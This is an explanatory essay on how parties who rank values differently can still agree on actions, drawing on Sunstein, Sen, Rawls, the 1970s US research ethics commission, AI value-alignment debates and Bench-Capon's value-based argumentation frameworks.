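# How parties who rank values differently can agree on what to do

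## What it means to agree on an action but not on values

Parties to a decision reach practical agreement when they all accept the same course of action, whatever their reasons. A party is any person, organisation, country or software agent whose acceptance matters. Judges reach practical agreement when they sign the same ruling on different grounds, and so do business partners who pick the same office, one for the rent and the other for the view. Lawyers, philosophers and economists have long studied how people agree on what to do while disagreeing about what matters most, and computer scientists now study it too.

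A value is something a party holds to be worth promoting, such as life, property or safety. A party's value ranking is the order of importance it gives its values. Parties often share the same values but rank them differently. A party's ranking can also change with circumstances. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who values freedom above safety but reverses the two during a pandemic.

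To choose an option, a party needs both a ranking of values and a view of how far each option promotes or harms each value. That view is its value interpretation. Lera-Leri and colleagues illustrate this with funeral dress. In Western cultures mourners wear black to show respect, while Asian cultures favour white. Two families could both rank respect first and still find each other's clothes offensive. A value system combines the ranking, or numerical weights that serve the same purpose, with the interpretations. Two parties facing the same options can therefore differ in ranking, in interpretation, or in both.

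Lera-Leri and colleagues used the European Values Study to compare countries on two values, religiosity and permissiveness. Denmark and Estonia rank them almost identically, with permissiveness well ahead in both. But the two countries differ on whether homosexual couples make equally good parents. On a scale from −1 to 1, the judgement associated with permissiveness is 0.46 in Denmark and −0.23 in Estonia. The measure is rough, because the "permissive" judgement is just the opinion of people who do not consider religion important. Still, someone who saw only the rankings would have expected the two countries to agree.

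Evidence can resolve some differences of interpretation, such as whether a safety valve works, but not a family's disagreement about which colour is respectful. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes disagreements that facts cannot settle because the parties disagree, in part, about which facts matter and how.

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, put the distinction between ranking and interpretation into numbers. They call the interpretation a "grounding" and express the importance of the values as weights that add up to one. For a single choice, party *j*'s score for option *a* comes to

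$$S_j(a) = \sum_i w_{ij}\,A_i(a)$$

where $A_i(a)$ is how well the option serves value *i*, and $w_{ij}$ is how much party *j* cares about that value. Only the weights vary from party to party. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues grant that people may read values differently, but they assume a near-consensus on meaning, of the kind they see in medicine, because otherwise there would be no common basis for comparing one party's weights with another's. The funeral is a case where that assumption fails.

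### Ava and Ben buy a boiler

Suppose Ava and Ben own a house together and need a new boiler. They agree on each model's scores for safety and low cost, from 1 (worst) to 3 (best). Ava ranks safety first and Ben ranks low cost first. Each compares boilers on their first value and uses the other only to break ties. One shop stocks models X, Y and Z, and another stocks P, Q and R.

| Boiler | Safety | Low cost | Ava's order | Ben's order |
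|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | 1st | 1st |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 2nd | 3rd |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3rd | 2nd |
| P | 3 | 1 | 1st | 3rd |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 2nd | 2nd |
| R | 1 | 3 | 3rd | 1st |

In the first shop, both parties choose X because it scores highest on both values. It would win under either ranking and any weights, so neither has given way or learned anything about the other's priorities.

In the second shop, Ava wants P and Ben wants R. Q is second choice for both, but whether they accept it depends on what each will put up with and how cold the house gets if they buy nothing. If each insists on at least 2 points for their favoured value, Ava would take P or Q and Ben would take Q or R, so they can settle on Q. If either insists on 3, that person would reject Q, and no boiler would be acceptable to both.

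Suppose Q has sold out, leaving no boiler that both Ava and Ben find acceptable. They might trade, with Ben accepting P if Ava lets him choose the cheap kitchen he wants. They might also toss a coin or ask a plumber to decide. A vote wouldn't help, because with only two people in the house it would end in a tie.

Parties who rank values differently can agree on what to do in three ways. They can make the same choice for different reasons, settle on an option that all find acceptable although it is nobody's favourite, or agree on a procedure and accept its outcome.

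All this assumes that Ava and Ben judge the boilers the same way. If Ben counts repair bills and so considers P the cheapest of the three, he will choose P, as Ava does, even though they differ in both ranking and interpretation. If instead he comes to agree with her that safety matters most but distrusts P's automatic shut-off, they will rank their values the same way but disagree about which boiler to choose. A shared ranking is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement on what to do.

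### One choice, several reasons

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) calls the kind of agreement that Ava and Ben reach on X "incompletely theorized." People agree on a result and on a narrow explanation for it, but leave the deeper theory open. For example, some people want to protect endangered species because they think humans have obligations to nature, others for the sake of ecological stability, and others because an obscure plant may one day yield a medicine. They can all support the same law. Sunstein contrasts this with John Rawls's "overlapping consensus," since Rawls looked more to shared abstract principles among people who disagree about particulars. Sunstein thinks judges depend on incompletely theorized agreements because they have many cases, little time, and colleagues they must go on working with. He argues from examples and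 does not count how often the strategy succeeds.

He also describes cases where people agree only on a phrase. Legislators who could not agree on how strict a regulation should be have agreed that it should be "feasible", or leave "a margin of safety", and have left the details to an agency. In effect, they have accepted that somebody else will decide later. They have not agreed on what to do, so their case is closer to Ava and Ben calling in the plumber.

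In *The Idea of Justice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2009) makes a similar point about moral criticism under the name "plural grounding". His modern example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One critic may object that the United Nations had not agreed to it, another that the invading governments did not know whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Someone else may care most that officials misled the public, or that the war was likely to spread violence. If all these considerations count against the invasion, the critics can conclude that it was a mistake without ranking them.

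That condition matters because people also offered reasons for the war. Sen sets aside two of them because they were false: that Saddam Hussein was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that he was working with al-Qaeda. Correcting these errors helped bring the reasons into line, but a person who thought removing a brutal dictator was enough to justify the war would still have stayed outside the agreement.

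This kind of agreement also applies only to the decision at hand. If the price of X doubles, Ben may no longer want to buy it, even though Ava's reason for buying it still holds. And we can't infer from their agreement on the boiler that they will agree on a kitchen.

### Relying on the comparisons that everyone shares

Parties who disagree about a whole ranking may still agree about parts of it. In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen proposes working with those parts by comparing the parties' rankings and keeping only the pairs of options that every party ranks the same way. He calls the result the "intersection" of the rankings. It is a partial ordering, meaning that it ranks some pairs but not others.

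For the first shop, the intersection contains two comparisons: X is better than Y, and X is better than Z. Ava and Ben disagree about whether Y or Z is better, but that hardly matters because X beats both.

In the second shop the intersection is empty. Ava prefers P to Q, Q to R and P to R, and Ben disagrees each time. The intersection doesn't support Q as a compromise either, because although Q is in the middle of both lists, Ava and Ben don't agree on any pair that includes it. If the shop also had a fourth boiler, S, that scored 1 on both values, they would both rank it below each of the others and could rule it out. They would still have no shared basis for choosing among P, Q and R.

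Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, distinguishes optimal options from maximal ones. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better than it. By the comparisons that Ava and Ben share, X is optimal, while P, Q and R are each maximal but not optimal. Sen claims that a maximal option is good enough for a reasoned choice. He cites Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks because it could not work out which was better, even though either would have been a sensible choice.

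One person's reasoning can also leave gaps in the ordering. Sen imagines a man, Ashraf, who can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf might think as hard as anyone can and still conclude that neither choice is at least as good as the other. Sen calls this gap "assertive" because it is a conclusion of the reasoning. A "tentative" gap is one that more information or thought might close. It makes sense for a group to postpone a decision over a tentative gap if there is time, but waiting does not help with an assertive one.

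Sen is not much troubled by the gaps, because he thinks many urgent questions fall outside them. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft both wanted slavery abolished. Sen supposes that Smith would probably have given markets a larger role in the society that followed than Wollstonecraft would, but they did not need to settle that to agree that slavery had to end. People with very different ideas of justice can agree that a persistent famine is a failure that calls for action, though they are much less likely to agree on exactly how much to tax petrol.

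This is more convincing as a way to rule out terrible options than as a way to choose among decent ones. Ava loses something if the house gets R, whereas the donkey loses nothing by going to either haystack. Telling her and Ben that P and R are both reasonable therefore still leaves them to choose between the two. Sen grants that reasoning alone cannot select among maximal options. The intersection also tends to shrink as a group grows, because a new party can remove comparisons from it but never add any, and a single dissenter is enough to remove a comparison that everybody else accepts. Discussion can restore some of these comparisons, as Sen hopes, if it changes how people rank the options.

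### Agreeing on how to decide

When the comparisons they share don't settle what to do, the parties can still look for a procedure for deciding. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome…* that courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise, rather than shared foundational values, hold societies together. They accept that better information and discussion can resolve some disagreements, but when disagreements come from incompatible worldviews, they recommend managing the conflict instead of searching for a common answer.

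The central example is a person who loses a court case and accepts the ruling because the process was valid. But Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that people also go along with decisions because the state forces them to, because they benefit from the arrangement, or out of inertia. American federal authorities, for example, had to enforce desegregation after the Supreme Court ordered it. Grudging obedience and real acceptance of a procedure can look the same from outside, so universal compliance is only weak evidence that people agreed.

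The parties can also disagree about the procedure. If Ben suggests a vote among the neighbours, and Ava knows they are thrifty, she will see his proposal as favouring R. Even with a fixed set of voters, different voting rules can produce different winners from the same ballots. A procedure helps most when the parties agree to it before they can tell whom it favours, or when they will face each other often enough that each expects to win sometimes.

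### Why AI systems raise the question

Software that supports decisions raises these problems because one system usually serves or affects many parties, its stakeholders. Yet most research on aligning AI with human values has assumed a single value system, as Lera-Leri and colleagues point out. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) describes social media moderation in which freedom of expression conflicts with protection from harm and groups differ over what counts as harmful, so users can disagree both about how to rank values and about how to interpret them. The parties can also be organizations. *ToolAlignBench* (2026) looks at AI agents in regulated industries, where the company that deploys an agent may want it to record wrongdoing internally and keep it confidential, while a regulator may want the agent to report it. However a developer settles such a conflict,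 somebody's priorities prevail, and *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) warns that the norms built into a system can give some people illegitimate authority over others. Developers may not notice that they are choosing. In *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024), Kasirzadeh reviewed projects that set out to include many people's values and found that they had decided whose values to count, how to measure them and how to resolve conflicts, often with little justification for choosing one approach over another.

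## A research ethics commission that agreed on cases but not on reasons

In July 1974 the US Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research to advise on what researchers may do to the people they study. Several scandals had prompted it, including the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis for forty years, until 1972, and left them untreated. The Commission's eleven members included doctors, lawyers, psychologists and ethicists. Over four years it advised on research with fetuses, children, prisoners and psychiatric patients.

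Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher on the Commission's staff, recalled in 1981 that its members usually agreed on what to recommend, down to the details. But when they asked which principles justified a recommendation, the Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones. *The Value of Consensus* (Benjamin 1995) quotes him as saying that "they could not agree why they agreed about it". In a 2004 oral history interview with HHS, the US health department, he similarly recalled that perhaps two of the eleven members dissented on each topic, while the others agreed for Protestant, Catholic or Jewish reasons. If he was right, the commissioners repeatedly did what Ava and Ben did with boiler X.

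### Research that cannot help the child

The Commission's hardest question about children concerned studies that put a child at some risk and offer that child no benefit. For example, researchers might want an extra sample of spinal fluid from a boy with leukaemia who is too young to consent, in the hope of helping later patients. Beauchamp (2006), who had succeeded Toulmin as staff philosopher, recalled in *Children and Clinical Research* that the issue stalled the Commission for about a year. Some people argued that strict limits would halt research on childhood diseases, and others that such studies use children for other people's ends. Most commissioners held views somewhere in between.

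The National Commission's *Research Involving Children* (1977) defined "minimal" risk as what healthy children normally meet in daily life or at a routine check-up, which covers giving a blood sample. Recommendation 5 of the report lets a local review board approve a study that exceeds this risk and does not benefit the child if the extra risk is minor, the procedures resemble ones the child already knows, and the study is likely to yield important knowledge about the child's own disorder. The parents must normally give permission as well, and children of about seven or older must agree. The commissioners approved the recommendation by nine votes to two.

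Nine commissioners published two justifications. Donald Seldin, Patricia King and Dorothy Height signed one, and Karen Lebacqz, Albert Jonsen, Joseph Brady and Eliot Stellar signed the other. The chairman, Kenneth Ryan, and the law professor David Louisell signed both.

Seldin's group saw the task as balancing ethical principles and deciding which comes first when they conflict. Its members pointed out that parents already let children ski and play contact sports, which carry more than minimal risk for doubtful benefit. They were also impressed by examples of tests and treatments that might well have come from slightly risky research. Lebacqz's group held that research must satisfy every principle to be ethical, which leaves less room for one principle to outweigh another. They relied more on whether a procedure was familiar to the child. By their reasoning, one more spinal tap is normal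 for a boy who has already had several.

Louisell hoped that these "alternative ethical rationalizations" would not confuse people, and he attributed the need for both to the difficulty of Recommendation 5. He added his own reason, that such research could be right, if ever, only when it met a social need comparable to the one behind drafting young people into the army.

This is good evidence that people agreed without fully sharing their reasons, but it doesn't match Toulmin's description very well. Lebacqz taught Christian ethics and Brady behavioural biology, yet they signed the same statement. Nothing in either statement is distinctively Catholic, Jewish or humanist. Both groups worked from the same three principles: beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm), respect for persons, and justice in distributing benefits and burdens. Both also appealed to parents' authority and to the benefit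 for later patients.

The statements don't refute Toulmin, because the commissioners may have kept their religious reasons out of a government report. But we depend on his memory for those reasons, and it was not always accurate. In the 2004 interview he described Tuskegee as a series of injections of cancerous substances, apparently confusing it with the scandal at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in New York.

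Some of the Commission's agreement also came from bargaining. Robert Turtle, a lawyer who voted against Recommendation 5, noted that his colleagues had accommodated him everywhere else. For example, he distrusted the idea that parents can consent for a child, so the Commission also required the child's agreement and made a child's objection generally binding. Benjamin calls this compromise rather than consensus, because each side gives something up and keeps its own moral view. He interprets the work of Britain's Warnock committee the same way. Its majority proposed allowing research on human embryos, but only for 14 days after fertilization. People who thought an embryo had the same moral status as an adult could accept that limit without changing their view.

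### The principles they did agree on

Congress had also asked the Commission to identify basic ethical principles. *The Belmont Report*, which the Commission submitted in 1978, identifies the same three that both groups had used for Recommendation 5. Beauchamp, who wrote most of the report, remembers the Commission differently from Toulmin. He finds the principles in some form in everything the Commission published. In his own interview for HHS, he said the report's only purpose was to explain the principles on which the Commission had operated.

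The dates favour Beauchamp's account. *The creation of the Belmont Report and its effect on ethical principles* (Nagai, Nakazawa and Akabayashi, 2022) traces the three principles to a meeting in February 1976, nineteen months before the Commission submitted its recommendations on children. Lebacqz proposed seven principles, Toulmin himself suggested an eighth, protection of the weak, and Brady reduced the list to beneficence, freedom and justice. The year before, the commissioners had also agreed on a principle and then split over cases, the reverse of the pattern Toulmin described. They accepted that a fetus deserves the same protection whether or not the woman plans an abortion, but disagreed about which experiments this ruled out.

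Still, they did not agree on very much. As Nagai and colleagues recount, the staff philosophers wanted "respect for persons" to mean respect for autonomy, and many commissioners refused. Beauchamp continued to think the principle was a "mishmash" that included considerations of harm. He guessed that the Commission's discussion of the entire Belmont Report filled fewer than 100 pages of transcript. The report also made no specific recommendations, so a member could sign it without conceding any disputed case. Toulmin later complained that the commissioners had not thought hard enough about how to balance the principles. They had agreed on a list of values but not on how to rank them, and they interpreted at least one of the values differently.

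Beauchamp and Toulmin each had a theory to defend, so I would not expect either man to have remembered the Commission as evidence against his own. Beauchamp co-wrote the best-known textbook that applies general principles to medical ethics. Toulmin and Jonsen wrote *The Abuse of Casuistry*, which defends reasoning from particular cases and attacks what they called the "tyranny of principles".

### Sunstein's agreements and Rawls's consensus

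Recommendation 5 closely fits what Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, calls an incompletely theorized agreement. He says people reach such agreements by moving to something more particular when they disagree about an abstraction. The commissioners could not settle whether society may put a child at risk for the sake of others, but they could settle how much risk to allow, in which procedures, and for knowledge about which disorders. Sunstein also sees this as a way of showing respect, because the winners can prevail on the decision without claiming to have refuted the losers' deepest beliefs.

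Moving to particular cases doesn't always produce agreement. Benjamin recounts how a hospital ethics committee tried for two years to write guidelines on treating pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses, whose faith forbids blood transfusions. Some members thought these patients had the same right to refuse a transfusion as anyone else. Some doctors saw the fetus as a second patient and could not in good conscience accept a refusal. The question was already as specific as it could be, and the committee gave up, described the competing principles, and left the decision to patient and doctor.

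Agreeing only on a phrase, as the legislators did with "feasible", can also be useful. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, points out that phrases such as "freedom of speech" let people write a constitution before they know what the words will require. The Belmont Report is an agreement of this kind. The Commission therefore agreed on both general principles and specific recommendations, but its members agreed least on how the principles led to the recommendations.

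John Rawls asked for more than this in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He describes an overlapping consensus, in which each party endorses the same principles of justice from within its own religious or philosophical doctrine. One citizen may support them because of a faith, another because of Kant's or Mill's philosophy. Rawls contrasts this with a modus vivendi, a truce that the parties keep only while neither can win. In his example, Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and repress heresy. They tolerated each other only where they had to, and either side would have stopped if it had become dominant. In an overlapping consensus, a party that gains power keeps honouring the principles because it believes in them.

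Benjamin applies Rawls's term to the agreement that Toulmin reported. This stretches the term, since Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, not medical procedures such as spinal taps. The Commission's record also can't show whether its members had a consensus in Rawls's sense or only a truce. Finding out would require seeing what they did after the balance of power among them had shifted, but the Commission disbanded in 1978.

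### When the reasons stay unstated

Recommendation 5 gave little guidance on new studies, just as Ava and Ben's choice of boiler gave them none on their kitchen. Robert Cooke, the other dissenter, complained that the Commission had offered no guidelines or examples for what counts as a "minor" increase in risk, and he correctly predicted that review boards would disagree. In *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards for Pediatric Research?*, Seema Shah and colleagues (2004) asked 188 board chairs to classify the risk of an allergy skin test on a child. Of these, 23% called the risk minimal, 43% called it a minor increase, and 27% called it more than a minor increase.

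Sunstein answers that people can reason by analogy from settled cases, and that saying less now leaves room to learn later. But people need some idea of which similarities matter before they can use an analogy. A board that thinks like Seldin's group might ask whether a new scan is any riskier than skiing, while one that thinks like Lebacqz's group will ask whether this child has been through anything like it. Rawls would hope for more help from shared principles, but they didn't help here, because Turtle used beneficence and justice to attack the recommendation that the majority had based on them.

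A more serious worry is that agreement can hide an injustice. Turtle argued that Recommendation 5 puts extra risk on children who are already ill, and that it doesn't require researchers to use healthy children when they would serve equally well. A sick or sedated child may also find it harder to object. He found these problems by examining the majority's reasons, and they would have been harder to spot if the majority had published only the recommendation. Commissions have a motive to keep such arguments quiet. In a passage that Benjamin quotes, two people who worked on a later US bioethics commission argued that a body that can only persuade needs near-unanimity to have any effect. That commission wrote of society's "obligation" to provide access to health care and avoided calling it a "right". Its critics complained that this took away language poor patients could use to press their claims.

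Sunstein accepts that people can agree on something unjust and that exposing the injustice sometimes takes a deeper theory, but he objects to making judges produce such a theory in every case. Rawls has a stronger defence, since his consensus must rest on moral grounds and only reasonable doctrines count towards it. But somebody has to decide which doctrines are reasonable, and people whose doctrines are excluded are unlikely to accept the decision.

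The agreement might also collapse under pressure. Rawls concedes that a consensus may well begin as a truce, but he thinks it can deepen over the years, as people who put up with toleration because they could not win come to value it and adjust their doctrines to fit. This is a plausible reading of European history, but it doesn't show how long the change should take. The government put a version of Recommendation 5 into the federal rules for research on children in 1983, and it is still in force. Once it was a federal rule, though, researchers had to obey it whether or not they found either justification convincing.

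### From medical ethics to AI

The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) took up Rawls's idea in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He argues that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, rather than try to find the one true morality and build it into their systems. An overlapping consensus is one way to find such principles, and Gabriel's main candidate is human rights, which people have defended from African, Islamic, Confucian and Western traditions. He also considers asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and combining their views by voting or a similar method. Human rights give developers a firm reason not to build a system that helps a government persecute a minority, but they are much less useful for deciding how bluntly a chatbot should talk to a grieving user.

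Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) turned to Sunstein instead. In *Bridging the gap*, they address a split between researchers who worry most about AI's present harms and those who worry most about long-term dangers from more capable systems. They propose that both camps back selected policies together while keeping their separate reasons. This is sensible for a law that both camps already want, but it doesn't help them divide a limited budget between their concerns, where their rankings conflict.

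Brent Mittelstadt (2019) doubts that agreement on principles is worth much. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, he counts at least 84 initiatives that had published ethical principles for AI and had seemingly converged on something close to the four in Beauchamp's textbook (autonomy, beneficence, avoiding harm, and justice). He argues that such principles work in medicine because doctors have a shared aim of helping the patient, long-standing professional norms, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and courts and licensing bodies to answer to. AI developers lack these, so their agreement on a word like "fairness" hides deep political disagreement.

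The Commission's experience supports him. Its members shared their principles and still argued for a year over one recommendation, but they ended with a rule specific enough for Cooke and Turtle to vote against. By Beauchamp's count, the Belmont Report was one of 17 volumes, and the others dealt with subjects such as research on prisoners and children. The AI initiatives had mostly stopped after writing general principles like those in the Belmont Report.

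Elizabeth Seger (2022) replied to this kind of criticism in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance*. She grants that developers can't easily turn high-level principles into design rules, but thinks the principles matter mainly because they influence the culture of the people who build AI. That may be true, but it would be hard to measure.

Gabriel has since put more weight on procedure. In *A matter of principle?* (2025), he and Geoff Keeling argue that the principles for an AI system should come from a fair process, so that developers can justify the system's behaviour to the people it affects. Unlike a short list of universal rights, the process can also produce different principles for different uses. The parties no longer need to share principles at the start, though they still have to agree on the process.

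## The insulin dispute and conclusions that hold under every ranking of values

The members of the National Commission found out what they agreed on by meeting for four years. In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon (2003) shows how to calculate some points of agreement from the arguments alone. He lists the arguments on each side of a dispute and works out which ones a person can accept under each ranking of the values at stake. Some arguments are acceptable under every ranking, so people who rank the values differently should still accept them.

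His main example comes from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that is not his fault. Before he falls into a coma, he rushes to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is out, but he goes in and uses some of her insulin. Jules Coleman, a philosopher of law, thought Hal may take the insulin but must compensate Carla, while George Christie, a law professor, thought he may take it without compensating her.

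### Arguments that attack and defend

Bench-Capon built on a theory that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Dung ignored the content of arguments and recorded only which ones attack which, so a dispute becomes a diagram of points joined by arrows. If Y attacks X and Z attacks Y, then Z defends X. A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and the set defends every member against every attacker. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. It represents a position that a person could hold consistently and defend against every attack.

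When no chain of attacks loops back on itself, there is a quick way to find the preferred extension. Accept every argument that nothing attacks, strike out whatever those arguments attack, and repeat with what is left. Coleman's view of the insulin case needs three arguments:

- **A:** Hal may take the insulin, because people may use the property of others to save their own lives.
- **B:** It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights.
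- **C:** If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so we accept it and strike out B, which leaves A with no attacker. The preferred extension contains A and C, so Hal may take the insulin and should pay for it.

Arguments that attack each other in a loop cause trouble. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009), in *Abstract Argumentation and Values*, imagine two colleagues, Trevor and Katie, travelling to a conference in Paris. Trevor wants to fly because it is quicker, and Katie wants to take the train because it is more pleasant. Their arguments attack each other, so there are two preferred extensions, one for each argument, and Dung's theory gives no reason to choose between them. Yet neither thinks the other has made a mistake. Katie can admit that flying is quicker and still want to take the train.

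### When an attack succeeds

Bench-Capon's addition is to label each argument with the value it promotes. He calls a ranking of those values an audience, a term he takes from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that the strength of an argument depends on the people it addresses. An attack is now only an attempt. It becomes a defeat unless the audience ranks the value of the attacked argument above the value of the attacker. If val(*x*) is the value of argument *x*, then for audience *a*:

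$$x \text{ defeats } y \iff x \text{ attacks } y \ \text{ and not }\ \mathrm{val}(y) >_a \mathrm{val}(x)$$

An attack between two arguments with the same value therefore always succeeds. To find out which arguments an audience accepts, we delete the attacks that fail for that audience and treat what remains as one of Dung's diagrams.

An argument is objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, subjectively acceptable if at least one does, and indefensible if none does. "Objectively" here means only that no ranking of the values lets anyone reject the argument.

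### Life first or property first

A promotes life, while B and C promote property. If an audience puts life first, B's attack on A fails and C defeats B because both promote property, so the audience accepts A and C. If the audience puts property first, B defeats A, but C still defeats B, so the audience again accepts A and C. A and C are therefore objectively acceptable, and B is indefensible.

Christie did not want to insist on compensation, so he added an argument from life:

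- **D:** Nobody should die because they are poor. Hal could take the insulin even if he had no money, and since a poor Hal would not have to pay, neither does a rich one.

D attacks C. For people who put life first, D defeats C, so nothing defeats B. But B still cannot defeat A, so they accept A, B and D. For people who put property first, D's attack on C fails, so C still defeats B and they accept A, C and D. Everyone still agrees that Hal may take the insulin, but the ranking now determines whether he must pay.

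Without the values, D would defeat C, B could then defeat A, and the agreement on A would be lost. With them, A stands because D defeats C only for people who put life first, and B can't defeat A for those people.

They accept both A and B, although B attacks A. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, use "even though" to interpret such pairs, so Hal may take the insulin even though it infringes Carla's rights. They say people should act only on the accepted arguments whose attacks all succeed. B's attack on A fails, so B is a reason for regret but not for leaving the insulin where it is.

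Someone who wants Hal to pay might answer Christie that courts punish even starving people who steal food. This argument also appeals to property, so it will not move anyone who puts life first, and people who put property first already think Hal should pay. To persuade Christie, an opponent has to argue from the value he ranks highest. Politicians routinely adapt their arguments in this way. Bench-Capon and Atkinson recall that Margaret Thatcher's party told its own conferences that tax cuts for high earners were fair, and told the rest of Britain that the cuts would benefit everyone.

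The opponent can appeal to Carla's life:

- **F:** Hal is endangering Carla, who needs insulin too.

F attacks A and has the same value, so it defeats A unless something defeats F. Bench-Capon has C attack F, because Carla is not in danger if Hal compensates her properly. For people who put property first, C defeats F and Hal may still take the insulin. For people who put life first, D has already defeated C, which would have been too weak to defeat F anyway, so F defeats A. Only people who rank property above life now accept A, Hal's argument from life.

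### Why facts come before values

In the usual version of the story, Hal checks that Carla has plenty of insulin before he takes any. This gives argument G, that Carla has plenty, which attacks F. Bench-Capon says people who put life first can't dismiss G as they dismiss arguments from property, because if Carla has plenty, she is not in danger, and denying it would be wishful thinking. He therefore treats fact as if it were a value and requires every audience to rank it first. Bench-Capon and Atkinson give a simpler example, in which Katie cannot take the train during a rail strike, however much she prefers comfort to speed.

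With G in place F falls for everyone, and A is objectively acceptable again.

| Arguments considered | Accepted if life comes first | Accepted if property comes first | What both conclude about Hal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, C | A, C | He may take the insulin and should pay |
| D added | A, B, D | A, C, D | He may take it |
| F added | B, D, F | A, C, D | Nothing |
| G added | A, B, D, G | A, C, D, G | He may take it |

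If nobody knows how much insulin Carla has, there is a further argument, H, that she is short of it. G and H attack each other with equal force, so each ranking allows two preferred extensions. People who put property first reach the same conclusion in both, since for them compensation answers F whether or not Carla is short. For people who put life first, whether Hal may take the insulin at all depends on whether she is short. Bench-Capon lets the person who needs persuading believe whichever of G and H suits them. Anyone who wants to persuade them must therefore establish beforehand how much insulin Carla has or find an argument that works either way.

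### One position for each ranking

Bench-Capon proves that every audience has exactly one preferred extension, which is never empty, as long as no loop of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value. G and H form a single-value loop, which is why they produced two preferred extensions. Any other loop contains at least two values, so at some point an argument with the lowest-ranked value attacks an argument with a higher-ranked one. That attack fails, which breaks the loop. Once every loop is broken, accepting unattacked arguments and striking out their targets can lead to only one result. The proof assumes that the audience has ranked all the values. If it leaves two unranked, attacks between arguments with those values succeed in both directions, and a loop can survive.

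Some loops even help people agree. Suppose argument A, based on life, attacks argument B, based on property. B attacks C, also based on property, and C attacks A. In Dung's theory a person can't accept any of the three. If life ranks first, C can't defeat A, so A stands and defeats B, which leaves C standing too. If property ranks first, A can't defeat B, so B defeats C. Only C attacked A, so A stands again. Bench-Capon shows that any loop with an odd number of arguments and exactly two values contains at least one argument that everyone must accept.

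Two audiences that rank values in opposite orders may accept the same arguments in a loop of four, or they may accept none in common. *Agreeing to Differ* (Bench-Capon, 2002) compares two such loops, each with two arguments for each of two values. If the values alternate around the loop, one audience accepts the first and third arguments and the other accepts the second and fourth. If the arguments that share a value are next to each other, both audiences accept the same two arguments.

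Working out what one audience accepts is fast, because the time grows in proportion to the number of arguments and attacks. Checking every audience can take much longer, because three values can be ranked in six ways and ten values in more than 3.6 million. One ranking that rejects an argument shows that the argument is not objectively acceptable, but confirming that it is acceptable may mean trying every ranking. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne prove that deciding whether an argument is objectively acceptable is co-NP-complete. A method that was fast in every case would therefore mean that P equals NP, which is an open question.

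In practice this matters less than it sounds. Many disputes involve only two or three values, and we can stop tracing a line of attackers as soon as a value comes up for the second time. If we know the parties' rankings, we also don't need to check anyone else's. Suppose Katie puts comfort first, then company, then speed, while Trevor puts company first, then speed, then comfort. Katie will take the train whatever happens, and Trevor would rather have company than get there sooner, so both go by train. If Trevor puts speed first instead, they travel separately. In both cases they know what to do, although other travellers could reasonably choose differently.

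### What the result depends on

The conclusion that Hal may take the insulin holds for every ranking of life and property, but only given this list of arguments, attacks and labels. Coleman's three arguments made compensation objectively acceptable too, until Christie thought of a fourth. So an argument that every audience accepts today may be one that nobody has tried hard enough to attack.

Someone also has to draw up the list, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon automate part of this work in *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others*. They describe a situation as a set of states, the actions that lead from one to another, and the values that each change promotes or demotes. A program then derives the arguments from this model. That makes it harder to overlook an argument, but a person still has to decide what belongs in the model. In *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, each agent instead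 constructs its own arguments from statements compatible with its values. This is closer to how people argue, but it lacks the shared list that Bench-Capon's guarantee depends on.

The conclusions depend on the labels as much as on the list. All audiences in Bench-Capon's framework share the labels, so the parties can rank values differently but can't disagree about which value an argument serves. Each argument also has just one label, and the choice is not always obvious. C began as an argument about property, but it attacks F on the ground that Carla can replace her insulin and stay alive. Because C is still labelled "property", people who put life first have to treat it as too weak to defeat F.

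When Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne reworked the case in 2007, they based the argument for compensation on Carla's life instead. Their version has 12 arguments and four values: Hal's life, Carla's life, Hal's wealth and Carla's wealth. When both people have money, an audience can accept that Hal should take the insulin and compensate Carla if it ranks his life above her wealth and her life above his wealth. Only six of the 24 possible rankings meet both conditions, so the conclusion is far from objectively acceptable. But it excludes only people who would let one person die to save the other money. This is the more useful result for Hal and Carla because it settles whether he should compensate her as well as whether he should take the insulin.

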